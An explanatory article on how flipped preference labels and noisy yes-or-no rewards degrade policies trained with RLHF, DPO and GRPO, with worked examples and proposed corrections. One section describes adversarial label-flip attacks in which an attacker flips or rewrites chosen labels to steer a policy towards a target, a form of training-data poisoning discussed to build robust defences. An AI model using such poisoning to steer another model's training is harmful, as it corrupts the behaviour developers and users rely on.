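# How corrupted preference labels lead reinforcement learning to worse policies, and which corrections prevent it

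## Preference labels, corruption, and three senses of a worse policy

Reinforcement learning from preferences trains an AI system on judgments of which of two behaviours is better. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than specify, such as a helpful answer. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, chooses between two responses to the same prompt. In robotics and simulated control, the judge compares two trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The recorded choice is a preference label. Training then shifts the system's policy, its probability of producing each possible response, towards behaviour labelled as better.

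Some labels are wrong because judges tire, misread or lack the knowledge to decide, and someone with access to the data can also alter labels on purpose. Standard training methods treat every label as correct, so each wrong label pushes the policy the wrong way. Datasets can also be too large to recheck by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and that the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million pairs.

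Training updates based on corrupted labels may only slow training, or they may leave the policy permanently worse. Which of these happens, and which corrections (changes to the loss, the reward or the data) prevent lasting harm, depends on what "corrupted" and "worse" mean. Researchers use both words in several ways.

### From comparisons to a policy

Suppose a language model receives a single prompt, "How many days did February have in 1900?" The right answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The model has two possible responses, "28" and "29", and before preference training it gives "28" with probability 0.4 and "29" with probability 0.6. This starting policy is the reference policy, π_ref.

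Most work assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two rewards:

P("28" preferred to "29") = σ(r("28") − r("29")), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the rewards are 2 and 0, the judge prefers "28" with probability σ(2), about 0.88. Rewards of 102 and 100 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Because the model allows for inconsistent judgments, about 12 labels in 100 will favour "29" even without corruption. A flip, by contrast, occurs when the recorded label is the opposite of the true label, which is the one the uncorrupted judging process produced.

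The classic pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns such labels into a policy in two stages. First comes a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives one number per response. Training fits its scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to maximise

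expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and the KL weight β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

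This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, "28" has weight 0.4 × e², about 2.96, and "29" has weight 0.6, so the solution gives "28" with probability 0.83. With β = 2 the figure is 0.64. As β approaches zero it approaches 1, and as β grows without limit it falls back to 0.4, whatever the labels said. Identical labels, clean or corrupted, can therefore move a policy a great deal or hardly at all.

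Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same solution in one step. They rearranged the formula to express the reward through the policy: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

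−log σ( β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] ).

In the example, a policy that gives "28" with probability 0.83 makes the expression inside σ equal to 2 at β = 1, which is the true reward gap. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. A flipped label swaps the winner and loser in the loss, so the update raises the probability of "29" relative to "28". In the two-stage pipeline, the same flip distorts the reward model and affects the policy only through that model's scores.

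### Yes-or-no rewards

The February question has a checkable answer, so training on it doesn't need comparisons. A program can give a reward of 1 for "28" and 0 for "29". This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as a newer stage of language-model training, separate from preference tuning.

A widely used algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy answers each prompt many times (64 in that paper), and each response receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the response's advantage, determines how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that response. With a success rate p of 0.4, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), about 0.49. The correct response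 "28" then has an advantage of about +1.22, and the incorrect response "29" has one of about −0.82. The KL penalty stays in the objective.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to two divisions in GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right. GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, which softens the penalty on long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr.GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions, so the advantages in the example become +0.6 and −0.4. They also set β to zero, reasoning that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves.

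When β is above zero, training can settle at a success rate below 1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed an idealised GRPO in which each update finds the exact optimum and the policy can take any form. Each new policy is then the reference policy times exp(advantage/β), normalised. This is the RLHF solution with the advantage in place of the reward. Each update changes the success rate, which changes the advantages in the next round. In the February example with β = 2, the success rate climbs from 0.40 to 0.649, then to 0.655, and settles near 0.656. This is a fixed point, a success rate that a further update leaves unchanged.

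### Random, pair-dependent and adversarial corruption

In the simplest account of corruption, every label runs the same risk. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, let each comparison flip with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, which they take to be below one half. If p is the clean probability that "28" wins, the recorded probability is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which equals ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

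At ε = 0.2, a clean probability of 0.88 becomes 0.73. Its margin over 0.5 shrinks from 0.38 to 0.23, which is 60% of the original. This multiplier, 1 − 2ε, is the signal factor J, the share of the clean learning signal that remains after the noise.

Yes-or-no rewards need two rates, because a checker can be lenient without being harsh, or the reverse. The false positive rate ρ+ is the chance that a bad response earns a 1, and the false negative rate ρ− is the chance that a good response earns a 0. The signal factor is now

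J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, "28" receives an average reward of 0.8 and "29" receives 0.1, so the gap between them, J, shrinks from 1 to 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) points out that J is known in statistics as Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that gives no information, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε.

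All of this corruption is random, because the chance of a flip depends at most on the true label. The February question suggests that real errors might instead be pair-dependent, meaning that some pairs are more likely to be flipped than others. Because 1900 is divisible by four, a hurried judge is likely to pick "29", but the same judge would rarely get the number of days in June wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each pair its own flip probability, modeled from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the gap between the rewards that the policy implicitly assigns to the two responses.

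The average flip rate can be low even when most labels on some questions are wrong. Suppose that 5% of pairs are traps like the February question, with a flip probability of 0.8, and the labels on the rest flip with probability 0.05. The overall flip rate is just under 9%, so J is about 0.83. On the trap questions alone, J is −0.6.

In adversarial corruption, an attacker chooses the errors instead of their occurring at random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who may flip any K or fewer labels, perhaps to steer the policy towards a chosen target. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) considers a stronger attacker, who inspects the whole dataset and then rewrites up to a given share of the entries, both trajectories and labels.

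They write ε for that share, which differs from a flip rate. Random flips at a rate of 0.1 scatter across the data, whereas an attacker with a share of 0.1 can concentrate all of it on one topic. A guarantee that holds for every possible choice of K labels therefore also covers K accidental flips, but a guarantee for random flips need not hold against an attacker.

### A flipped comparison is not a flipped reward

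*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) gives the central proof that noise leaves a policy worse off. The proof covers yes-or-no rewards, not preference labels. The same J appears in both settings, but flipping a reward has a different effect from flipping a preference label.

A flipped comparison reverses the ranking of two responses. For example, it records "29" as better than "28", and it cannot produce a tie. A flipped reward changes the reward of only one response, so the checker may give a reward of 1 to both "29" and "28". If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt's rewards.

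The errors also affect the policy in different ways. Flipped comparisons are stored in a dataset, and a logistic loss converts the frequencies of recorded choices into reward gaps. This conversion is nonlinear, so if flips move the preferred response's frequency 40% closer to one half, the reward gap does not shrink by exactly 40%. In the model of El Mansouri and colleagues, by contrast, a new random draw determines whether each sampled response gets the wrong reward, and the error enters through the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The error rates may vary between prompts, but all wrong responses to the same prompt have the same chance of receiving a reward of 1.

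GRPO can also run on scores from a reward model fitted to comparisons, so the two settings overlap, but they still differ. The reward model gives the same response the same score each time, so its errors repeat, whereas those of a checker that errs at random would average out. Its scores are also continuous, so El Mansouri and colleagues use a threshold to convert them to yes or no before applying their correction. They list richer rewards as future work.

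### Three yardsticks for "worse"

In the comparison version of the February question, with β = 1, the reference policy gives "28" with probability 0.40, and the best policy under the penalised objective gives it with probability 0.83. A real training run has a limited number of labels, so even with clean ones it might reach only, say, 0.78. The policy it produces is the clean-trained policy, which is trained with the same algorithm and settings as the corrupted run but on uncorrupted labels.

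Suppose a run on corrupted labels ends at 0.70. Its policy is worse than both the clean-trained policy and the best one, but much better than the reference policy, so the training was worth doing. If the run had ended at 0.30, its policy would be worse than all three, and the developer should have kept the reference policy. A corrupted run could also end at 0.80 by chance in sampling, above the clean-trained policy but still below the best.

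Comparing a policy with one trained on clean data isolates how much worse the corruption made it. Yang and colleagues use this comparison when they bound how far DPO's policy on attacked data can be from its policy on clean data, although a bound on distance does not show whether the difference is harmful.

Much of the theory instead measures how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy available. Chowdhury and colleagues take that to be the policy that optimises the penalised objective with the true rewards, while Mandal and colleagues use a target policy fixed in advance. The shortfall includes error from having too little data, which clean labels would not remove. An upper bound on the shortfall therefore limits how bad the result can get, but it cannot show that the corrupted run did worse than a clean one would have.

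The reference policy is the lowest of the three standards, and if the trained policy falls below it, training has made the policy worse. Mroueh proved that with clean yes-or-no rewards, the fixed point of GRPO has a higher success rate than the reference policy.

When El Mansouri and colleagues write that noise leads to a "strictly worse" policy, they mean worse than the policy trained on clean rewards. At the same β, the fixed point is lower under noisy rewards than under clean rewards. They prove in the same paper that the policy trained on noisy rewards still beats the reference policy as long as J is positive.

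## Theory: what random flips do to learning from comparisons

Random flips at a rate ε multiply a response's margin over a 50% win rate by the signal factor, 1 − 2ε. If the true reward gap between two responses is Δ, the better one therefore has a recorded win rate of

ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

Training then fits the reward gap that would produce this rate in a clean dataset. That gap is the log-odds of the recorded rate:

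inferred gap = ln[ ((1 − ε)e^Δ + ε) / (εe^Δ + 1 − ε) ].

### The order survives, but the gaps shrink

As long as ε is below one half, the recorded win rate rises with Δ and equals one half when Δ is zero. The better response therefore still wins most of the recorded comparisons. However good it is, it cannot win more than a share 1 − ε of them, so the inferred gap cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.2 this ceiling is about 1.39. Small gaps shrink roughly by the signal factor 1 − 2ε, here 0.6, and large gaps shrink much more:

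| True gap | True win rate | Recorded win rate at ε = 0.2 | Inferred gap | Inferred gap ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.17 |

If ε were above one half, the labels would on average favor the worse option in every comparison. This could not be detected from the labels alone, because a flip rate of 0.8 with all the true gaps reversed produces the same win rates as a flip rate of 0.2 with the gaps as they are. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which estimates flip rates from held-out comparisons, therefore treats the rate as identifiable only below one half.

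With three or more responses, random flips also break the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, reward gaps add up, so if A is 2 above B and B is 2 above C, then A is 4 above C. At ε = 0.2, the three inferred gaps are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No set of rewards matches all three, so the fitted rewards can only approximate them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences depart from Bradley–Terry, the fitted rewards depend on how often each response appears in the data.

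If the data cover every pair of responses equally often, random flips don't change how a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the fit ranks responses by the sum of their win rates against all opponents. Flipping each label with probability ε < 1/2 turns every win rate p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which changes all the sums by the same increasing formula and so preserves their order.

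That protection disappears when judges compare only some pairs of responses. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 5, and judges compare only three pairs: 2 with 0, 4 with 2, and 5 with 0. Clean labels would recover all four rewards. At ε = 0.2, the fitted rewards are 0, 0.99, 1.97 and 1.36, so the second-best response gets the highest reward. This happens because the best response was compared only with the worst one, and at this ε the fitted gap between two directly compared responses can't exceed 1.39.

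### What the policy loses

A policy trained purely to maximise reward depends only on how the rewards rank the responses. With unlimited data, even coverage and a model flexible enough to fit any rewards, it puts all its probability on the top-ranked response, which is the same one it would choose with clean labels. Random flips therefore don't make the final policy worse, but they increase the number of labels needed to learn it.

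Zhang and Ying give a version of this for control tasks in *Sign-SZPO*. Their algorithm compares trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a slightly altered one, takes a majority vote over many comparisons, and moves the policy towards the alteration if it won and away from it if it lost. They assume that the preference probability is a smooth, strictly increasing function of the reward gap, symmetric around one half. Random flips preserve these properties but flatten the curve by the factor 1 − 2ε. It follows from their error bound that keeping the voting error constant requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons per step, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The guarantee is for a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help, which may not be the best policy.

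Under a KL penalty, the size of the reward gaps also matters. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with two responses to which the reference policy gives equal probability. The true reward gaps are 2 and 4, and β is 1. A policy trained on clean labels gives the better responses probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98, while one trained on labels with ε = 0.2 gives them 0.73 and 0.79. These probabilities match the recorded win rates because the reference policy is even and β = 1. If the worse response to each prompt has a reward of 0, the noise lowers the average true reward from 2.84 to 2.31. The reference policy averages 1.50, so training on the noisy labels still helps. More labels would not close the gap between the two trained policies, because these figures already assume an unlimited supply.

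Lowering β offsets some of the shrinkage, but no single β restores the clean policy on both prompts. The optimal policy depends on the gap divided by β, so restoring the clean policy requires β = 0.99/2, or about 0.49, on the first prompt and β = 1.32/4, or about 0.33, on the second.

A single value of β can still recover most of the lost reward. At β ≈ 0.41, the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy matches that of the policy trained on clean labels. Its probabilities are 0.92 and 0.96, and its average true reward is less than 0.01 below the clean figure. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) explains that if a developer fixes how far the policy may move instead of fixing β, multiplying all rewards by a constant does not change the result. Only the unevenness of the shrinkage still does harm, and that harm is tiny in this example, so nearly all of the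 loss came from keeping a β that suited clean labels. With limited data, however, dividing by a smaller β also magnifies every error in the inferred gaps.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compresses rewards on purpose. Bradley–Terry rewards don't account for diminishing returns, so a policy can gain a lot of reward by polishing responses that were already good. The loss calculated above is a real loss only if the developer wants more of the true reward at every level.

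### When some pairs flip more often than others

So far ε has been the same for every pair, but it can also vary. If the better response in one pair truly wins 70% of the time, and labels on that pair flip with probability 0.6, its recorded win rate is 0.6 + (1 − 1.2) × 0.7 = 0.46. The worse response looks better, and collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking. As with the February question, a dataset can contain such a pair even when its average flip rate is low.

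Unequal flip rates can reverse the apparent ranking of two responses even when every rate is below one half. Suppose response A beats response C 90% of the time, but 40% of the labels on that pair are flipped, while response B beats C 70% of the time with no flips. A then wins 58% of its recorded comparisons with C, and B wins 70%. Unless someone compares A with B directly, B appears better.

Such errors can also spread to other pairs. A reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so labels on some pairs change the scores of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes how this works in DPO. Of the rewards that the policy's parameters can express, training selects the ones whose predicted win rates are closest to the recorded ones, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons.

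When a reward model uses the same parameter for long and short responses, flipped labels on one group can reverse its preference on both, and cleaner labels on the other can prevent this. In the flip model of Xu and colleagues, the flip rate can rise with the length of the responses. Suppose labels flip at a rate of 0.6 on long pairs and 0.05 on short ones. Suppose also that citing a source truly wins 70% of comparisons at either length, and that a single parameter sets the reward for it. The recorded win rates are then 0.46 for long pairs and 0.68 for short ones, and the parameter fits their average, weighted by the number of pairs. If long pairs make up more than about 82% of these comparisons, the average is below one half, and the model penalises sources even in short answers, where few labels were flipped. If long pairs make up a smaller share, the average is above one half, and the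 model correctly rewards sources at both lengths.

Uneven flip rates can also make a reward model prefer the worse answer in a new pair, even if it ranks every training pair correctly. Suppose correct answers have a reward 2 higher than incorrect ones, and length is irrelevant. In half of the pairs, the correct answer is 100 words longer and the labels are clean. In the other half, it is 100 words shorter and each label flips with probability 0.4, because length impresses judges. The recorded win rates of the correct answer are 0.88 and 0.58. A model that weights only correctness and length fits both rates exactly, with 1.15 for correctness and 0.85 per extra 100 words. It ranks every training pair correctly, but it prefers an incorrect answer that is 200 words longer than the correct one.

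*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) explains geometrically how random flips differ from flips that depend on the features. The weights of a linear reward model form a vector. Its direction determines how responses are ranked, and its length determines the size of the gaps between their rewards. If flips are random and the features have a symmetric distribution, then with unlimited data the flips shorten the vector but don't change its direction. Flips that depend on the features can change the direction, even when they affect only a minority of pairs.

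Luo and colleagues simulated flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and measured the angle between DPO's arrow and the true one. The angle averaged 0.38 radians (22 degrees) under random flips and 0.59 radians (34 degrees) under feature-dependent flips, compared with about 0.15 radians for correct labels in both designs. The larger angle under random flips probably reflects limited data, since the theory predicts that random flips should not turn the arrow when there is enough data. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, which assumes one known flip rate, brought the arrow's length closer to the truth but left both angles practically unchanged.

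### Building the flip rate of each pair into the loss

Xu and colleagues use their flip model to correct DPO. In their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), a logistic regression predicts each pair's flip probability, ε_x, from its features. If p is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the recorded choice, the loss is

−log[ (1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p) ].

Compared with ordinary DPO, this multiplies the strength of each update by

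(1 − 2ε_x)p / [ (1 − 2ε_x)p + ε_x ].

When ε_x is 0, the factor is 1 and the method is plain DPO. When ε_x is 0.5, the factor is 0 and the label has no influence. Above 0.5, the factor is negative, so the update favours the response labelled as the loser. When the policy favours neither response (p = 0.5), the factor is 1 − 2ε_x.

Xu and colleagues prove that, given the correct ε_x for every pair, the best policy under this loss on corrupted labels is also the best policy under the ordinary loss on clean ones. But ε_x is hard to find. A recorded win rate of 0.46 might come from a response that truly wins 70% of the time but has its labels flipped 60% of the time, or from one that truly wins 46% of the time and has clean labels. Telling these cases apart requires assumptions about how flips relate to the features. A second theorem shows that gradient descent finds the right flip model if the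 policy's preference probabilities are already right. Because each theorem assumes what the other proves, neither covers training that starts with both the flip model and the preference probabilities wrong.

In practice they warm up the flip model by fitting it to an early version of the policy, then alternate between updating the two. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, the policy ranked 97% to 99% of clean test pairs correctly with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

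The features also limit which errors the method can describe. The length features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between them, so the predicted flip rate is the same whichever response is longer. The model can therefore represent judges who tire of long texts, but not judges who favour the longer text, which is the bias in the 200-word example.

The FA-DPO experiments suit the method fairly well, because the flips came from the same kind of logistic model that it uses, although the researchers let it use only the length features. With an average of 10% of labels flipped in the HH Golden dataset, a small language model trained with DPO still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly. But even at this low flip rate, its win rate against its starting model, as judged by another AI model, fell from 87% to 34%, which means it did worse than the starting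 model. FA-DPO's win rate was 89%.

### A limited number of training steps

These derivations mostly describe where training ends when labels are unlimited. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses training on a limited dataset, with few enough steps that the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value. Its results cover DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. The paper measures accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the truly preferred response. Because accuracy depends only on which response in each pair has the higher implicit reward, in the example with gaps of 2 and 4 it would stay at 100% while the average true reward fell from 2.84 to 2.31.

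They consider two kinds of noise. In the first, each label flips with probability ε. In the second, which they call uncertainty, the better response wins with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses. A larger ω moves every choice closer to 50/50, and errors are more common when the gap is small. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a rule of the same form to imitate human annotators, citing psychological research on how people compare things. Uncertainty harms the policy less than random flips do, because it divides every gap by the same ω and doesn't cap the gap's size. Training with β/ω in place of β would therefore restore the clean policy exactly.

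Im and Li's theorem concerns a simplified language model. The model represents each prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the embeddings form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere. The preferred response is a particular token in one cluster and the opposite token in the other, so training has to find the boundary between the clusters. Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the labels' average pull towards the correct boundary by 1 − 2ε but leaves the sampling error unchanged. Accuracy therefore stays high until the pull is no longer clearly stronger than the sampling error.

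More exactly, if N is the number of comparisons and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, accuracy stays near 100% while

ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N),

where C depends on how far apart the clusters are. Up to that limit, the error rate is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), with d the number of dimensions. For loose or poorly separated clusters, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. This is the same dependence on the flip rate as in Zhang and Ying's algorithm.

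As the flip rate ε approaches ½, accuracy falls almost linearly to 50%. This is because flipping only the labels that were previously left alone reverses all of the model's predictions, so the accuracy at a flip rate of 1 − ε is one minus the accuracy at ε.

The formal conditions are much stricter than this outline suggests. They require the two cluster centres to be more than about 157 degrees apart. They also cap this angle at a value that depends on N, and both requirements can hold only when N exceeds e^24, or about 26 billion comparisons. The cap looks like a by-product of the proof, since wider separation should make the task easier. Even so, the theorem is better evidence for the shape of the accuracy curve than for the flip rate that a given dataset can tolerate.

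Im and Li remark that if each label had its own flip probability, the theorem would apply with the average rate in place of ε. That can hold only if the rates are unrelated to the content of the pairs, because the proof relies on flips being random within each cluster. Flips concentrated on one side of a cluster would tilt the boundary, as Luo and colleagues describe.

In their experiments, accuracy followed the predicted curve even under conditions far from those the theory assumes. They trained a linear model with each of the three losses on simulated data with 512 dimensions and between 200 and 2,000 comparisons, raising the flip rate from 0 to 0.5. When clusters were tight or there were many comparisons, accuracy stayed almost flat over a wide range of flip rates before dropping. It declined much earlier with loose clusters or few comparisons.

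They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on two Anthropic datasets that test for particular attitudes. The average embeddings of the two classes were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the first dataset held up at higher flip rates, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall steadily as the flip rate rose. Separation also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of the same model had larger distances (19.5 and 7.2) and was the most robust to flips, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest distances (10.3 and 3.3) and was the least robust.

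## Theory: whether noise lowers the endpoint or only slows training

When a policy learns from yes-or-no rewards, a checker keeps scoring new responses from it. Random errors by the checker might average out and only lengthen training, or they might leave the policy permanently worse. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors leave GRPO with a lower success rate however long it trains. Rad and colleagues conclude that errors change only the speed of learning, as long as the signal factor J is positive.

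The conflict mostly disappears once the KL weight β is specified, because the first result requires β > 0 and the second assumes β = 0.

### How flipped rewards shrink the advantage

El Mansouri and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time. Let p be the policy's success rate on that prompt. Correct responses earn a reward with probability 1 − ρ− and incorrect ones with probability ρ+, so the mean recorded reward is

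μ = ρ+ + Jp,

and because every recorded reward is 0 or 1, the variance is μ(1 − μ).

If the reference policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p = 0.2, clean rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. GRPO then gives correct responses an advantage of +2 and incorrect ones −0.5, a gap of 2.5. With a checker that has ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.3, so that J = 0.5, correct responses earn 0.7 on average and incorrect ones 0.2. The mean reward μ becomes 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.458, so the average advantages are +0.87 and −0.22, a gap of 1.09. In general, noise changes the gap from 1/√(p(1 − p)) to J/√(μ(1 − μ)).

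It is tempting to blame all of this on the factor J, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a uniform compression of the rewards would cancel out. The harm comes from the extra variance that the flips add:

μ(1 − μ) = J²p(1 − p) + pρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+(1 − ρ+).

The first term is the compressed clean variance, and the other two come from the randomness of the checker. In the example, the three terms are 0.04, 0.042 and 0.128. With only the first term, the standard deviation would be 0.2 and the gap would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, exactly as with clean rewards. The other two terms increase the denominator without changing the numerator. Since they are never negative, the noisy gap is smaller than the clean one at every success rate, and the proof uses this result.

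### Where repeated updates settle

The next step uses the idealisation from Mroueh, in which each update finds the exact optimum of the penalised objective. That optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by the exponential of the advantage gap divided by β:

p_new/(1 − p_new) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) × exp( J / (β√(μ(1 − μ))) ).

This formula is Theorem 4.2 of El Mansouri and colleagues, written in terms of odds. Their version has a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero, and the example omits this constant. With J = 1 and μ = p, the formula becomes Mroueh's recursion for clean rewards.

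In the example, the reference odds are 0.25. With β = 1, the first clean update multiplies them by e^2.5, about 12.2, which raises the success rate to 0.75. The first noisy update multiplies them by e^1.09, about 2.98, and reaches only 0.43. Later updates start again from the reference odds and use the current success rate only to compute the advantages. The runs then develop as follows:

| Update | Clean rewards, β = 1 | Noisy rewards, β = 1 | Noisy rewards, β ≈ 0.47 |
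|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Limit | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Corollary 4.3 is the general result that, at the same β, the fixed point is strictly lower under noisy rewards than under clean rewards. More updates do not help, because the noisy run has already converged.

By Proposition 4.4, the policy still beats the reference policy after any number of updates. When J is positive, the exponent is positive, so each update multiplies the reference odds by more than one. The proposition doesn't guarantee that each update improves on the last, and even the clean run peaks at 0.75 and then falls to 0.68.

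The last column of the table shows that a weaker penalty can make up for the noise. The required β is the original β times the factor by which noise shrinks the advantage gap at the target success rate. At p = 0.68 this factor is 0.5 × 0.466/0.498, or about 0.47. Theorem 5.4 in the same paper shows that the same factor multiplies GRPO's gradient. Random noise therefore acts like too strong a pull towards the reference policy, much as it did with comparisons.

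But the factor depends on the success rate, so one β doesn't suit every prompt. Suppose the reference policy succeeds half the time on a second prompt. At β = 1, clean training raises the success rate to 1, while noisy training raises it to 0.73. Lowering β to 0.47 raises the noisy result only to 0.90. No positive β would bring it to exactly 1, because the checker's false negatives keep the rewards varying even when nearly all responses are correct.

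Dr.GRPO doesn't have this problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantage gap is 1 with clean rewards and J with noisy ones, so replacing β with Jβ restores the clean policy exactly on every prompt with the same error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues keep β unchanged and correct the rewards instead.

### A gap in the proof

The proof of Corollary 4.3 relies on the noisy and clean curves, which give the next success rate as a function of the current one, each having a single fixed point. In that case the noisy curve's fixed point is lower, because the noisy curve lies below the clean curve everywhere and both are continuous and stay between 0 and 1. But Mroueh shows that the clean curve can have several fixed points, and that 1 is almost always one of them.

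Lowering the curve cannot raise its smallest or largest fixed point, but a fixed point of the lower curve can still be above one of the original curve's. In the example, the clean curve has fixed points near 0.68, 0.935 and 1. If the checker accepts every correct answer and half of the incorrect ones, J is still 0.5, and the noisy curve has fixed points near 0.43, 0.98 and 1. The last two are well above the clean fixed point at 0.68.

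The corollary still holds for runs that settle, because training starts at the reference policy. The fixed point at 0.935 repels, so a clean run that gets above it climbs to 1, and one that stays below it settles at 0.68. The clean curve falls until p = 0.5 and rises afterwards, so between 0.2 and 0.935 it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends, 0.75 and 0.935. A clean run that starts at 0.2 therefore never passes 0.935, and neither does a noisy run, since its curve is lower. At any noisy fixed point in this range, the clean curve is above the current success rate, so the fixed point must be below 0.68. On prompts where the clean run does pass the repelling point, it climbs to the clean curve's largest fixed point, which is higher than any noisy one.

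Some runs never settle at a fixed point. Mroueh proves convergence only for runs that start close enough to a fixed point, and only if the slope of the curve there is between −1 and 1. With a reference success rate of 0.001 and β = 5, the clean curve has a fixed point near 0.009, but its slope there is about −1.06, and the success rate ends up alternating between roughly 0.002 and 0.06. Corollary 4.3 still holds for the order of the fixed points here, but training doesn't end at them.

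Real training also only approximates the optimum at each update. Mroueh shows that if these errors in the policy's probabilities add up to at most δ, measured by total variation distance, the success rate ends within 2δ of the fixed point. In a test with clean rewards, Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems at β = 0.1. The average gap between measured and predicted success rates shrank during training and then levelled off. The success rate quickly reached 1 on some prompts and oscillated on others, as the recursion allows.

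### Without a penalty, J decides the direction

Rad and colleagues study many small gradient steps instead of exact optimisation, and they first leave out the KL penalty. Let b = 1 − p be the probability of a bad answer and η the learning rate. Their equation is

db/dt = −η × J/√(μ(1 − μ)) × [b(1 − b)]².

The middle factor is the same advantage gap as before. The term b(1 − b) appears once because a policy that almost always succeeds or almost always fails produces responses with little contrast to learn from. It appears again because a given change in the log-odds moves the probability only slightly when the probability is near 0 or 1.

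Everything on the right except J is positive as long as b is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J settles the direction:

- If J is positive, b falls towards 0 and the policy learns to answer correctly.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic movement. The limited number of responses in each group still pushes the policy around at random.
- If J is negative, b rises towards 1 and training destroys whatever ability the policy had.

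Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition. If the policy initially never produces a correct answer, b stays at 1 under any checker, because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

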